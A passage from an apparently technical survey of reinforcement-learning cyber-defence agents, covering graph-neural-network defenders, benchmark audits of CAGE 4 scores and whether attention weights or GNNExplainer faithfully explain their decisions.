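Policy dissection is a way to study the inside of an agent's neural network. It was originally used to match the activity of individual neurons to an agent's movements, so that stimulating a neuron produces a chosen movement. In a four-month ARCD project, Cambridge Consultants tried to use it on agents in simulated computer networks. The team matched neurons in the first layer to the observations that activated them, and identified which neurons mattered for which actions. Revell shows two neurons whose activity correlates with single observations.

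This is a modest result, because each first-layer neuron is computed directly from a weighted sum of the inputs and will often track one of them. According to Revell, the later layers discard information that is "unimportant" to the policy instead of encoding every possible observation. It is unclear whether they keep everything the policy needs. Looking at what they discard could help check explanations, because an alert that leaves no trace in the later layers can't be the reason for the action. To connect the last hidden layer to the actions, the team developed an additional neural network called Juvenal, which would also need checking. Frazer-Nash concludes that policy dissection "does not immediately transfer" to cyber security. Neither account reports how accurate the team's readings of the neurons were.

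Another ARCD project, at BAE Systems, predicted an agent's behaviour without examining its internals. In *Machine Theory of Mind for Autonomous Cyber-Defence*, Swaby, Stewart and colleagues (2024) object that post-hoc methods usually describe how a model reached a decision but not why. They borrow the idea of "theory of mind", the human ability to infer what others want and believe. Their graph neural network uses an agent's past behaviour to predict its goal and its route.

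Swaby and colleagues tested the model on a simulated office where people change desks. The attacker prefers certain users, whose machines are in different places in each episode, and the model has to predict which machine the attacker will target and what route it will take. They score a predicted route by how far its probability would have to move through the network to match the real route, divided by the network's diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between any two machines). In a network of diameter six, a prediction that puts all its probability on a machine three links from the correct one has an error of 3/6 = 0.5. They report accurate predictions for attackers that were new to the model, on networks of various shapes.

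In Revell's earlier, preliminary results, the model predicted which user the attacker was after more accurately than it predicted the exact machine. It also predicted the user better on networks of 90 machines than on networks of 30. The team suspected this was because the defender often won on the smaller networks.

Both accounts report results for attackers only. A similar model trained on a defender could warn an operator that the defender will probably isolate the payroll database next. The warning would be valuable, but it wouldn't explain the defender's choice, and the model making the prediction would be another neural network that nobody can interpret.

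### A readable copy

A decision tree maps an input to an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. To copy a policy into a tree, a developer runs the policy for many episodes, records each observation with the action chosen, and fits the tree to these records. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several attempts, including one on emergency control of power systems. Researchers are still looking for ways to keep the trees small, as in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026).

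Nyberg and colleagues fitted a decision tree to one of their defenders and found that the tree didn't fully represent the policy. The defender works from a database of machines and relations and treats machines of the same type alike unless their relations differ, so it can handle a network that gains or loses machines. The tree's input was tied to the particular machines in one network, so the tree could copy the defender's choices there but couldn't express the general rule behind them. The researchers suggest extracting rules in formal logic instead, which could refer to "any server" without naming one, but they left that for later work.

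Frazer-Nash and Howard Science had a different problem when they used a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by mutation and selection, to build an explanatory layer around a black-box model. The method worked in simple cases but was unsuitable where one input has several valid outputs, so it can't be used for policies trained with PPO unless someone develops it further. In the middle row of the table, for example, Restore and Analyse each have a probability of 0.42, so even the best copy that always names one action will be wrong 58% of the time.

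A copy that scores well can still fail when an operator needs it. Suppose a defender restores a machine in 5 steps out of 100, and a tree matches it on the other 95 but never predicts Restore. The tree agrees with the policy 95% of the time but is wrong about every action an operator is likely to question. Behavioural summaries have the same weakness. Cardiffuni's Remove actions almost never find an attacker, but an operator who cancelled them all for that reason would also cancel the one in 215 that could evict an attacker.

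This matters less to developers. As a simple precaution for operators, whoever builds the tree can measure its agreement with the policy separately for each action, to reveal failures on rare actions. The software can also check whether the tree picks the same action as the policy on the current observation, and show no explanation if it doesn't.

A tree that passes that check may still choose an action for a different reason than the policy does. The tree might restore a server because of the access digits while the policy responds to the exploit digits, and they will agree whenever both kinds of digits are set. Telling the reasons apart requires running the tree and the policy on an observation where only one kind is set.

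## What does a defender lose when it cannot see how the network is connected?

Hiding parts of a policy's input, or copying the policy into a decision tree, can only show how the policy uses the information it receives. Most flat observations don't include which machines connect to each other, so these methods can't show how a policy would use that information. A network of four machines is enough to show what a defender loses without it.

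### Two networks with the same alerts

Suppose a company has a laptop, a file server, a mail server and a payroll database. An attacker controls the laptop, and the defender can't evict them. The sensors have just reported exploits that gave the attacker user access to both servers. The database is clean. In Network F, the file server connects to the database and the mail server doesn't. In Network M, it is the other way round.

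| Machine | Digits in the flat observation | Links in Network F | Links in Network M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Both servers | Both servers |
| File server | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Laptop, database | Laptop |
| Mail server | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Laptop | Laptop, database |
| Payroll database | 0, 0, 0, 0 | File server | Mail server |

The defender can restore one machine before the attacker moves on to the database. It should restore the file server in Network F and the mail server in Network M. But the flat observation is the same 16 digits in both cases, and a policy that receives the same input gives the same probabilities. If it restores the file server with probability $p$, it restores the mail server with probability $1-p$ at most. When the two networks are equally common, its chance of choosing correctly is therefore

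$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

at best, however long it trains. A policy with a memory might do better, if the attacker's earlier moves gave the layout away. A policy that trains only on Network F can also do better, because training will favour the file server, but only for as long as the network stays the same.

A flat observation can include the links. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) uses Yawning Titan, a simple simulator of networks under attack, with an observation that includes the adjacency matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every machine and a 1 wherever two machines connect. Including this matrix would add 16 numbers to the example above and 169 to the observation in CAGE 2. The policy would then receive different observations for networks F and M. But the list would still have a fixed length and a fixed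 order, which cause other problems.

### Why adding or moving a host breaks the policy

The first layer of an ordinary neural network has separate weights for each position in the list. If positions 5 to 8 have always held the file server's digits, training fits the weights for those positions to the file server. If an administrator then lists the mail server first, without any change to the computer network or the attack, an alert about the mail server reaches the weights fitted to the file server. The output that used to restore the file server now restores the mail server.

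Adding a host is worse because it stops the existing policy from running at all. A fourteenth host in CAGE 2 would lengthen the observation from 52 digits to 56 and the list of actions from 145 to 156, but the policy is built for the old sizes. Developers could leave spare positions for future machines. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) think this is unlikely to work. The same position can stand for different kinds of machine in different networks, so the policy would have to learn every arrangement from scratch.

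Laptops join and leave an office network every day, so a defender that needs retraining each time would be of little use.

### From a list to a graph

The remedy is to give the policy a graph, in which each host has its own short list of features, such as its alerts and its subnet. A graph neural network then updates every host using its neighbours, a step known as *message passing*. Sandoval and colleagues write it in general form as

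$$x_u^{(\ell+1)} = \phi\Big(x_u^{(\ell)},\ \bigoplus_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \psi(u,v)\Big)$$

Here $x_u^{(\ell)}$ is the list of numbers for host $u$ after $\ell$ layers, and $\mathcal{N}(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $\psi$ computes a message from each neighbour. The operator $\bigoplus$ combines these messages in a way that doesn't depend on their order, such as a sum or an average, and $\phi$ computes the host's new numbers from its old ones and the combined message. Training adjusts $\phi$ and $\psi$, which are the same for every host.

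A made-up version is enough to solve the example. Let $c$ be 1 if the attacker has access to a machine, and let $v$ be 1 if the machine is the payroll database. Each machine's score for Restore is $3c$ times the sum of its neighbours' $v$ values. In Network F, the file server scores 3 and the other machines score 0. Turning the scores into probabilities, as before, gives the file server 0.87 and each of the others 0.04. In Network M, the same formula gives the mail server 0.87.

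Listing the machines in another order changes nothing, because a sum doesn't depend on order. If a fifth machine joins, the policy scores it with the same formula.

Each layer lets a host's numbers reflect hosts one link further away. After two layers, the laptop's numbers can reflect the database, two links away. More layers would extend this reach, but Sandoval and colleagues note that performance drops quickly as layers are added, an effect called over-smoothing. Their agent has two. The agent in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) also has two layers, but one version adds a summary of the whole network to every host's numbers, so a distant break-in can still affect the agent's choice.

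Some agents let a host give more weight to some neighbours than to others. In a *graph attention network*, a small learned function computes a score $\eta(u,v)$ for each neighbour from the features of both hosts and the link between them. The policy turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{\exp(\eta(u,v))}{\sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(u) \cup \{u\}} \exp(\eta(u,w))}, \qquad x_u^{(\ell+1)} = \alpha_{uu} W_s\, x_u^{(\ell)} + \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \alpha_{uv} W_t\, x_v^{(\ell)}$$

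The matrices $W_s$ and $W_t$ hold learned weights. If the file server's scores are 2 for the database and 0 for the laptop and for itself, the database gets a weight of 0.79 and the other two get 0.11 each. Such weights may or may not explain a decision.

The last step is to choose an action. The policy passes each host's final numbers through the same small neural network, which outputs one score for each kind of action. With 11 kinds of action, four hosts give 44 scores and five hosts give 55. The policy then turns all the scores into one set of probabilities. For actions that affect the whole network, such as Sleep, Sandoval and colleagues add up a score from every host. King and colleagues' policy chooses whether to block traffic between two subnets by multiplying the subnets' numbers entry by entry and feeding the result to a further layer.

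### Four agents that can handle a changing network

Symes Thompson and colleagues built an *entity-based* agent, which treats each host as a separate object and uses the same weights for all of them. Its transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, lets each host's numbers influence every other's, but its input doesn't include the links between hosts. The agents built by Sandoval and colleagues and by King and colleagues take a graph as input. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Tim Dudman and Martyn Bull present TERLA (Topological Extensions for Reinforcement Learning Agents), which puts a graph network in front of an ordinary PPO policy.

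| Agent | Input | Training | Test networks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symes Thompson and colleagues | Each host's vulnerability and whether the attacker holds it; no links | PPO in Yawning Titan, on one network or a new random one each episode | Random networks, including sizes not used in training | Flat PPO policy |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Subnet, number of open ports and malicious files for each host; number of connections on each link | REINFORCE, a simpler method than PPO, in CAGE 2 against Meander | CAGE 2 with user machines added or removed | The same design trained on each variant |
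| King and colleagues | Hosts with features, and the links between them | PPO in Yawning Titan, CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 | New random networks; CAGE 2 with hosts reordered, added or removed; CAGE 4 | Flat policies, another graph agent and two leading CAGE 2 entries |
| TERLA | Mission phase, local layout and two types of alert for each host | PPO in CAGE 4 | The five CAGE 4 defenders' parts of the network | Flat PPO policy |

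In the clearest test of reordering, King and colleagues trained three versions of their agent on the standard CAGE 2 network and then shuffled the position of every host. Two versions used the same weights for all hosts, and their scores changed by less than 2%. The third received the same graph but joined the numbers representing the hosts into one fixed-order list before choosing an action. Its score fell to −1,950.72, barely better than the −1,999.41 from choosing actions at random.

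The two versions with shared weights also coped with the addition or removal of a single host, except that removing an Enterprise server hurt the version that scored each host from its neighbourhood alone. King and colleagues think this version couldn't detect when another subnet needed attention. Both versions struggled when eight more user machines joined the network.

The shared-weight versions have this flexibility but score slightly worse on the original network. Summed over both attackers and all three episode lengths, the better of the two scored −60.14, compared with −54.57 for Cardiff's entry.

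Sandoval and colleagues kept the structure of the three subnets and varied the number of user machines. The policy trained on the standard network had about the same median score as policies trained for each variant, although its results varied more on the networks that differed most from the original. All the trained policies sometimes let the attacker disrupt the operational server. The study compares only policies of the same design, so it doesn't establish that the graph works better than a flat list on a fixed network.

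King and colleagues also credit the graph for their agent's strength against slower attackers. When they made the attacker skip half its turns, the penalty to Cardiff's defender rose by as much as 1,982%. That defender has two specialist policies and a rule for telling the attackers apart, and it used its specialist for B-line attackers against a slow Meander attacker. The failure seems to come from the rule, so a flat policy without such a rule might have avoided it.

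### How much do the links themselves contribute?

The entity-based agent handles networks of different sizes without seeing how the hosts are linked. Symes Thompson and colleagues scored it by adding up the share of hosts free of the attacker at each of 100 steps, so a perfect score is 100. An agent trained on 10-host networks averaged 93.8 on new networks of that size and 96.3 on 20-host networks. An agent trained on 20-host networks averaged 93.8 on 10-host networks and 96.2 on 20-host networks. In training, the flat policy did as well as the entity-based one when the network stayed the same, but did poorly when it changed every episode.

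One warning sign was that the agent trained on 40 hosts had a lowest result of 16.1 on 10-host networks, despite averaging 92.8. The lowest result on those networks for the agent trained on 10 hosts was 91.0.

Those averages mean that the attacker held fewer than one host at a time, about 0.6 out of 10 or 0.75 out of 20. The defender probably doesn't need a map in this version of the game, because it can see exactly which hosts the attacker holds and can restore one per turn. Restoring whichever host has fallen will usually be enough. All hosts also count equally, so the game has no equivalent of the payroll database.

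Scores like these can also miss break-ins. Bates and colleagues point out that simulators usually count compromised hosts at the end of a step. If the attacker takes a host and the defender restores it within the same step, the count doesn't change. They propose scoring each step by

$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\big(m_t^{\text{intra}},\ m_t^{\text{end}}\big)$$

where the two values are the number of compromised hosts during the step and at the end of it.

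King and colleagues set a harder task in Yawning Titan. They trained each policy on a single random network and tested it on 50 new ones of the same size. A perfect score is 1.

| Policy | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.168 |
| Flat list with a fixed-length code for the graph | 0.209 | 0.304 | 0.205 |
| Graph, hosts in a fixed order | 0.425 | −0.133 | −0.097 |
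| Graph, shared weights, neighbourhood only | 0.268 | 0.544 | 0.931 |
| Graph, shared weights and a network summary | 0.817 | 0.563 | 0.996 |

King and colleagues write that both shared-weight versions more than double the flat policies' scores. This is true at 40 hosts, but at 20 hosts neither version quite doubles the score of the better flat policy, and at 10 hosts the neighbourhood-only version barely beats the flat list. The scores also rise and fall in a way that is hard to explain. King and colleagues suggest that training on a larger network gave the policy more varied experience.

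The middle row is the most informative because that policy received the links and still did worse than the flat list at 20 and 40 hosts. Together with the entity-based results, this suggests that most of the improvement on new networks comes from using the same weights for every host. The links may add more when a decision depends on a route, as in Networks F and M, but these comparisons don't isolate their effect. A direct test would train the same agent twice, once with the true links and once with the links removed or shuffled.

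*General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (Ramamurthy and Dhir, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from agents trained on variations of the CAGE 2 network. After training on 32 layouts, one design that uses graph attention scored −214.71 with one layer and −61.62 with two. The second layer lets information travel two links instead of one, but it also adds weights to the policy, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the information travelling further.

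In TERLA, the links can't affect the choice of host. Its graph network condenses the whole segment into 70 numbers, which the policy uses to choose one of five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". A fixed rule then ranks the hosts by their alerts and selects the first one with the highest rank. In Network F and Network M the two servers have identical alerts, so TERLA would restore whichever came first in the list. Dudman and Bull explain that the CAGE 4 observation gives no basis for a better ranking, but they expect other environments to allow one.

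### Does training on more networks help?

An agent that must work on new networks should be trained on many. Ramamurthy and Dhir tested this with a generator that produces networks like the one in CAGE 2. They trained agents on sets of 4 to 1,024 layouts, against a mixture of the B-line and Meander attackers.

Performance fell as the number of layouts rose. The two designs based on a graph transformer remained comparable to Cardiff's flat policy up to 128 layouts, while the simplest design was comparable only with 16. A single policy must divide its limited capacity among all the networks it trains on. Training on varied layouts can still be useful, because a flat policy specialised for one layout can't run on a network with a different number of hosts.

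Ramamurthy and Dhir also tried a network of 1,000 hosts in ten subnets. Their agent averaged −2.40 against Meander and −50.77 against B-line. The attackers were slow, which makes any defender's scores look excellent. B-line disrupted the operational server only 23 times in 50 episodes of 100 steps, and Meander made hardly any progress. Ramamurthy and Dhir acknowledge that designing a good attacker for a network this large is difficult.

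### Where does the map come from?

Every graph-based agent must be given a graph of the network. In Yawning Titan, the graph is part of the game and is always correct. Ramamurthy and Dhir derive the links in CAGE 2 from the network's access rules, which specify what traffic may pass. CybORG doesn't define the connections inside a subnet, so Sandoval and colleagues assumed that every pair of machines in a subnet is connected, based on the moves available to the attacker.

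When Sandoval and colleagues ran the simulator, connections appeared that the configuration file didn't allow for. Their agent kept working, which they regard as a promising sign, but they didn't measure how many unexpected connections it could tolerate. They also warn that relying on the expected layout could become counterproductive when the real connections differ from it.

The made-up policy from earlier shows how that could happen. Suppose the company really has Network M, where the mail server leads to payroll and the defender should restore the mail server.

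| Map given to the policy | Probability of restoring the file server | Probability of restoring the mail server |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Link to the database missing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Out of date, showing Network F | 0.87 | 0.04 |

A wrong map can be worse than none. When the link is missing from its input, the policy favors neither server, so it could still be right half the time, and an operator might notice its uncertainty. Given the old map, it restores the wrong server with high confidence. An explanation of that mistake might correctly attribute it to a link that no longer exists.

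A defender can map a working network from its firewall rules or from recorded traffic, but neither is fully reliable. Firewall rules show which routes traffic may take, but the records of those rules may be out of date. Recorded traffic shows only the routes that machines have used, so it leaves out any open route that nobody has needed yet but an attacker could take.

One of the altered CAGE 2 games that King and colleagues used comes close to testing this. It adds paths from every machine in one subnet to two hosts in another, without notifying the defender. Two of the other altered games only reorder the hosts. Across the altered games, King and colleagues' agents held up better than the two competition entries.

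The defender's own actions also change how the network is connected. If it cuts off a subnet, the resulting graph may be unlike any it saw in training, and Ramamurthy and Dhir warn that such a sudden change can degrade performance significantly. They try to prevent this by adding a function that maps each new network into the range the policy was trained on. The policy can handle the mapped input, but its action will be right only if the new network requires the same response as the one it is mapped to.

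### Scores in CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE 4 generates a new layout for each episode, so it should be the best of these tests for agents designed to cope with change. King and colleagues trained five copies of their agent, one for each defender's part of the network. Their entry came fifth of 14 in the competition, scoring −193.68 against the winner's −113.81, and was the best that didn't rely on hand-written rules.

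Dudman and Bull evaluated TERLA over 100 episodes.

| Defenders | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Take no action | −6,650 | 1,420 |
| Flat PPO, with TERLA's waiting rule and altered reward | −6,300 | 940 |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 1,049 |
| Flat PPO | −2,825 | 912 |
| Five separate TERLA agents | −2,773 | 917 |
| One TERLA agent used in all five places | −2,048 | 799 |

The five separate TERLA agents did no better than flat PPO, since the 52-point gap between them is smaller than the standard error of about 90 on each average. The single TERLA agent is clearly ahead. It was trained and tested on the same five segments, so the result shows that one policy can guard segments of different sizes, which a flat policy can't do, but not how TERLA would do in another organisation. The single agent also learned from the experience of all five defenders, which could account for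 some of its lead.

All the TERLA scores are far below −193.68. Dudman and Bull left out the actions that block and allow traffic, and they set out to extend existing agents, not to win the competition.

### What the audit of CAGE 4 found

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (James Rice, Ji Hwan Park and Andres Kwasinski, November 2026) examines the simulator and the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison, because both have public code and trained weights. One is King and colleagues' agent, which the paper calls KEEP. The other is H-MARL Expert, in which a top-level policy chooses among lower-level ones. Rice and colleagues closely reproduced both published scores. They got −191.34 for KEEP and −131.34 for H-MARL Expert, whose published score is −129.53. But both scores depend on things that have little to do with defending a network.

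Most importantly, if the software sends a new order while a defender is still carrying out the last one, the simulator discards the new order without an error message. The team loses one point for every Restore order, even if the simulator discards it. The tables of rewards in the challenge's documentation don't list this penalty.

KEEP sends about 77 Restores per episode, and H-MARL Expert sends about 37. The penalty for Restores makes up 41.4% of KEEP's total loss and accounts for 40.3 points of the 50.9-point gap between the two defenders.

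KEEP and H-MARL Expert both have extra code that makes them wait until they are free to act. When Rice and colleagues switched it off, KEEP lost another 99.58 points per episode and H-MARL Expert lost another 145.98. H-MARL Expert's actions on the network were the same as before in all 100 episodes, so its additional loss came entirely from penalties for orders that never ran. Without the waiting code, only 4.49 points would separate the two defenders.

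The discarded orders matter for human supervision too. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple automatic supervisor that orders a Restore whenever it finds a compromised host. Against a more aggressive attacker than the standard one, only 60.5% of its orders to KEEP and 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL Expert took effect. Holding each order until the defender was free improved the scores by 172.7 and 316.3 points, respectively. Researchers studying human operators on this simulator could easily blame the operators, or the explanations they received, for orders that the simulator discarded.

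Chance also affects the scores. KEEP picks actions at random according to the probabilities it gives them, and the official test fixes the random numbers that create the network but not the ones that pick the actions. The random choice of actions produces 88.9% of the variation between KEEP's episodes. Two identical copies of KEEP differed by as much as 14.9 points over the same 100 episodes, more than the 4.65 points that separated first and second place in the competition. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action, its average score fell from −187.32 to −552.22.

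### What the audit changes

The most awkward finding for graph-based defence is that KEEP's public training program starts every episode from the same network layout and learns from only 5 of every 25 episodes it generates. There is no record that the published weights came from this program, so nobody outside the team can tell how many layouts KEEP was trained on.

Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP with a new network layout for each update. Three runs of the same length ended with scores of −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. The best matched the published agent, and the other two fell short. They also repeated the worst run with a single fixed layout. The fixed-layout run was ahead of the original at four earlier checkpoints but finished 70.4 points behind it. One fixed-layout run can't settle whether varied layouts help, especially since the answer can depend so much on when training stops.

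The audit also gives reason to doubt published rankings. Rice and colleagues checked five sets of results for four details: which version of each defender was run, how the scores were sampled and how widely they varied, what was measured on which scenario, and which attacker was used. None of the five included all four. One compared a system of seven defenders with systems of five. Another reported that 61% of KEEP's recovery actions were correct, without defining "correct". Rice and colleagues counted 45.6% of KEEP's Restores as going to hosts where the attacker was present, and 71.6% to hosts with an alert on record. The choice of attacker matters even more, since KEEP's average fell to −1,115.65 against the aggressive attacker.

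TERLA isn't among the results they checked, but some of their findings probably apply to it. Dudman and Bull knew that the simulator ignores orders to busy defenders, and TERLA waits until a defender is free. Their flat PPO policy doesn't wait, so its score of −2,825 may include penalties for Restores that never ran, and part of the single TERLA agent's lead could come from avoiding those penalties. Dudman and Bull also tested their agents without random choice of actions, whereas KEEP's published score involves it. The two are therefore hard to compare, but even KEEP's score without random choice, −552.22, is far better than TERLA's.

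The language models that Castro and colleagues used to control CAGE 4 defenders were also affected. In one episode, 101 of the 499 recorded decisions were orders to analyse a host while the defender was still setting up a decoy. The simulator discards such orders.

The tests in CAGE 2 and Yawning Titan don't have the problem of busy defenders, because every action there finishes in one step. The best evidence for shared weights is King and colleagues' reordering test, which was run in CAGE 2. A fall to the level of random play is much too large to be noise. The evidence that these agents can defend networks with constantly changing layouts is weaker, because more of it comes from CAGE 4. Rice and colleagues ask researchers who train agents on CAGE 4 to state how many different layouts they used.

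## Can a graph show why the defender acted?

A graph-based policy can restore the file server in Network F and the mail server in Network M because its input includes the links that differ between the two networks. Whether those links explain the choice depends on how the policy uses them. The policy's weights determine that use, and they are as hard to interpret in a graph neural network as in any other neural network.

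### Two claims of interpretability

Sandoval and colleagues write that their agent offers "interpretable defensive actions grounded in tangible network properties". Their first reason is that the input consists of things an analyst would recognise, such as a host's subnet and its number of open ports. Their second is that the policy scores every action on every host, so they can draw a grid showing the probability of each action on each host.

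The grid is useful because it could show an operator that the policy nearly restored the mail server instead. But a flat policy also outputs a probability for each of the 145 actions in CAGE 2, and anyone can arrange those in the same grid. Readable inputs aren't new either, since the digits of a flat observation translate back into words like "exploit". Between the input and the grid, the agent reduces each host to three unnamed numbers. Sandoval and colleagues show no attention weights and don't test any explanation.

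Dudman and Bull make a narrower claim in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, calling TERLA's set of actions "semantically meaningful and interpretable". The policy chooses only the kind of action, such as removing a malicious user shell or re-imaging a machine, and a fixed rule selects the host. The rule ranks hosts with alerts for both a malicious process and a malicious connection as most compromised, followed by hosts with only a process alert and then those with only a connection alert.

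This makes half of each decision easy to explain. If TERLA re-images a machine, the operator can learn exactly why it was that machine by reading the rule that selected it. The neural network chooses the action, such as re-imaging the machine instead of removing the shell, from a summary of the whole segment. Dudman and Bull noticed that the single TERLA agent re-images more and removes less in later phases of the mission, although its training reward doesn't depend on the phase. The actions' plain names make this pattern easy to describe but don't explain it.

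### Are attention weights an explanation?

Sandoval and colleagues' agent computes an attention weight for every link, and people often treat such weights as reasons for an agent's actions. In the earlier example, the file server's weights were 0.79 for the payroll database and 0.11 each for the laptop and itself. Someone who reads them this way would conclude that the policy restored the file server because of the database.

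The arithmetic alone doesn't support that conclusion. The layer applies a learned transformation to each neighbour's numbers, then multiplies the result by that neighbour's weight. If the features are the four digits of the flat coding, a clean database has only zeros, and 0.79 times zero is zero. The database then affects the result only by leaving less weight for the other two machines. If the database and the laptop instead had the same transformed numbers, swapping their weights would leave the policy's choice unchanged, but an operator looking at the weights would now credit the laptop.

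Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, raised this objection about networks that process text. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction. They found that neither held consistently. They ranked the words in each text by attention and by how strongly the prediction responded to them, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts on hockey and baseball. They could also often substitute very different attention weights and get almost the same output. In one negative review, the network's attention favoured "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave the same score.

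Agreement was much higher in a simpler network that doesn't mix the words' information before weighting them, at 0.65 or more for sorting texts into two classes. Graph networks do mix information, so by the second layer the laptop's numbers already include information from its neighbours, and a weight on the laptop is partly a weight on those neighbours.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about rankings but objected to the substituted weights. A network learns to compute attention as part of its overall training, whereas Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. They trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention, and the resulting weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.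 They then used the original and alternative weights to guide a simpler model. On film reviews, this model had an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The alternatives did clearly worse on three of four datasets, so the original weights had probably captured something real about which words matter.

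They also proposed retraining the network with every neighbour weighted equally, a check that would suit a defender. If performance stays the same, the network didn't need its attention, and nobody should use that attention as an explanation.

Researchers still disagree about whether attention faithfully explains a model's predictions. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the alternative networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained suggest that it doesn't always, and other researchers have found a way to produce deceptive attention weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. Some researchers use attention but check it, as in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), where they delete the sentences with the highest weights and see whether the prediction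 changes.

In a graph network, one link can also carry information to a host through several layers and routes. The usual shortcut is to average the link's weight over the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) instead multiply the weights along each route and add up the results in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*. In their example, a link has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Its use in the second layer contributes 0.25. Information it carries in the first layer must also pass through another weight of 0.25, so that use contributes only 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, for a total of 0.475.

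Shin and colleagues tested these scores by weakening one link at a time and measuring how much the network's confidence in its prediction dropped. For standard two-layer graph attention networks, the corrected score's correlation with this drop was 0.69 to 0.88 across seven datasets, compared with 0.08 to 0.37 for the simple average. They conclude that such networks are "highly explainable" when the scores are calculated correctly.

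Their results are much weaker for GATv2, the variant in Sandoval and colleagues' agent. The corrected score's correlation was only 0.05 to 0.27, and the simple average's was close to zero. The corrected score was still fairly good at picking out the links that would change the predicted label. The low correlations may be partly due to the test, which sets a link's raw score to zero. This lowers the link's weight only if the raw score was positive. All these networks classified items in existing datasets, so nobody knows how well the scores would work on a policy. On this evidence, an operator would learn very little from the raw attention weights of a GATv2 defender.

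### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced a method that works on any graph neural network built on message passing. It searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the same prediction. Each link gets a *mask*, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the link. At 1 the link works normally, and at 0 it is absent. The network's own weights stay fixed while the method adjusts the masks to minimise, in simplified form,

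$$-\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + \lambda \sum_{j,k} \sigma(M_{jk})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction to explain, $A$ is the matrix of links, $X$ holds the hosts' features and $\sigma(M)$ holds the masks. The first term grows as the prediction becomes less probable, and the second grows with every link that remains. Ying and colleagues also push the masks towards 0 or 1 and learn a similar mask for the features. Finally, the method drops the links with low mask values.

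The made-up policy for Network F gives the file server a Restore score of 3 because of its link to the payroll database, and gives every other machine 0. If the mask on that link is $m$, the score becomes $3m$ and the probability of restoring the file server is $e^{3m}/(e^{3m}+3)$. That is 0.87 for $m = 1$, 0.60 for $m = 0.5$ and 0.25 for $m = 0$. With a penalty of 0.1 per link, cutting the database link would reduce the penalty by 0.1 but raise the first term from 0.14 to 1.39, so the method keeps it. Cutting the other two links reduces the penalty by 0.2 and leaves the first term unchanged. Only the database link remains, and it is indeed why this policy chose the file server.

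Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs where they had planted the answer. For one graph, they attached 80 five-node "houses" to 300 other nodes. A node's label depended on its place in a house, so a good explanation should pick out the house. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than explanations based on attention or gradients. However, they set the size of each explanation to match the planted answer, and nobody would know that size in a real attack. Shin and colleagues later found that corrected attention was more accurate than GNNExplainer on two artificial graphs.

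A mask of 0.5 stands for half a link, which no real graph contains, and the network may respond to this unrealistic input. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) refers to a problem of "introduced evidence" with such soft masks.

GNNExplainer also selects evidence that is *sufficient* for a prediction but may not be *necessary*, as *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Suppose the file server led to two payroll databases and the policy would restore the server if it led to either one. The size penalty would then remove one of the two links from the explanation. An operator who knew that the database still shown was a disused copy might cancel the action, although the other database justified it.

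*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) therefore scores an explanation by the harmonic mean of its sufficiency $S$ and its necessity $N$,

$$\text{Faith} = \frac{2SN}{S+N}$$

In the example, removing the named link changes nothing, so $N$ is 0 and the whole score is 0, even though the link is perfectly sufficient.

### From a provenance graph to an action

Most of these methods explain a label. *PROVEX* (2025), for example, explains intrusion detections on provenance graphs to increase analysts' trust. A defender also has to choose an action, and DeepXplain is an attempt to explain both the detection and the action.

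Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, describe the defender underneath it. DeepStage is meant for advanced persistent threats, attackers who move slowly through several stages and leave only faint traces at each. It works in four steps:

1. Every 300 seconds, software turns the machines' logs into a provenance graph. Network alerts become nodes in the same graph.
2. A graph neural network condenses the graph into 128 numbers, $g_t$.
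3. A *stage estimator*, which keeps a memory of earlier graphs, outputs probabilities $p_t$ for normal activity and six stages of attack: reconnaissance, initial compromise, privilege escalation, lateral movement between machines, command and control, and exfiltration (stealing data).
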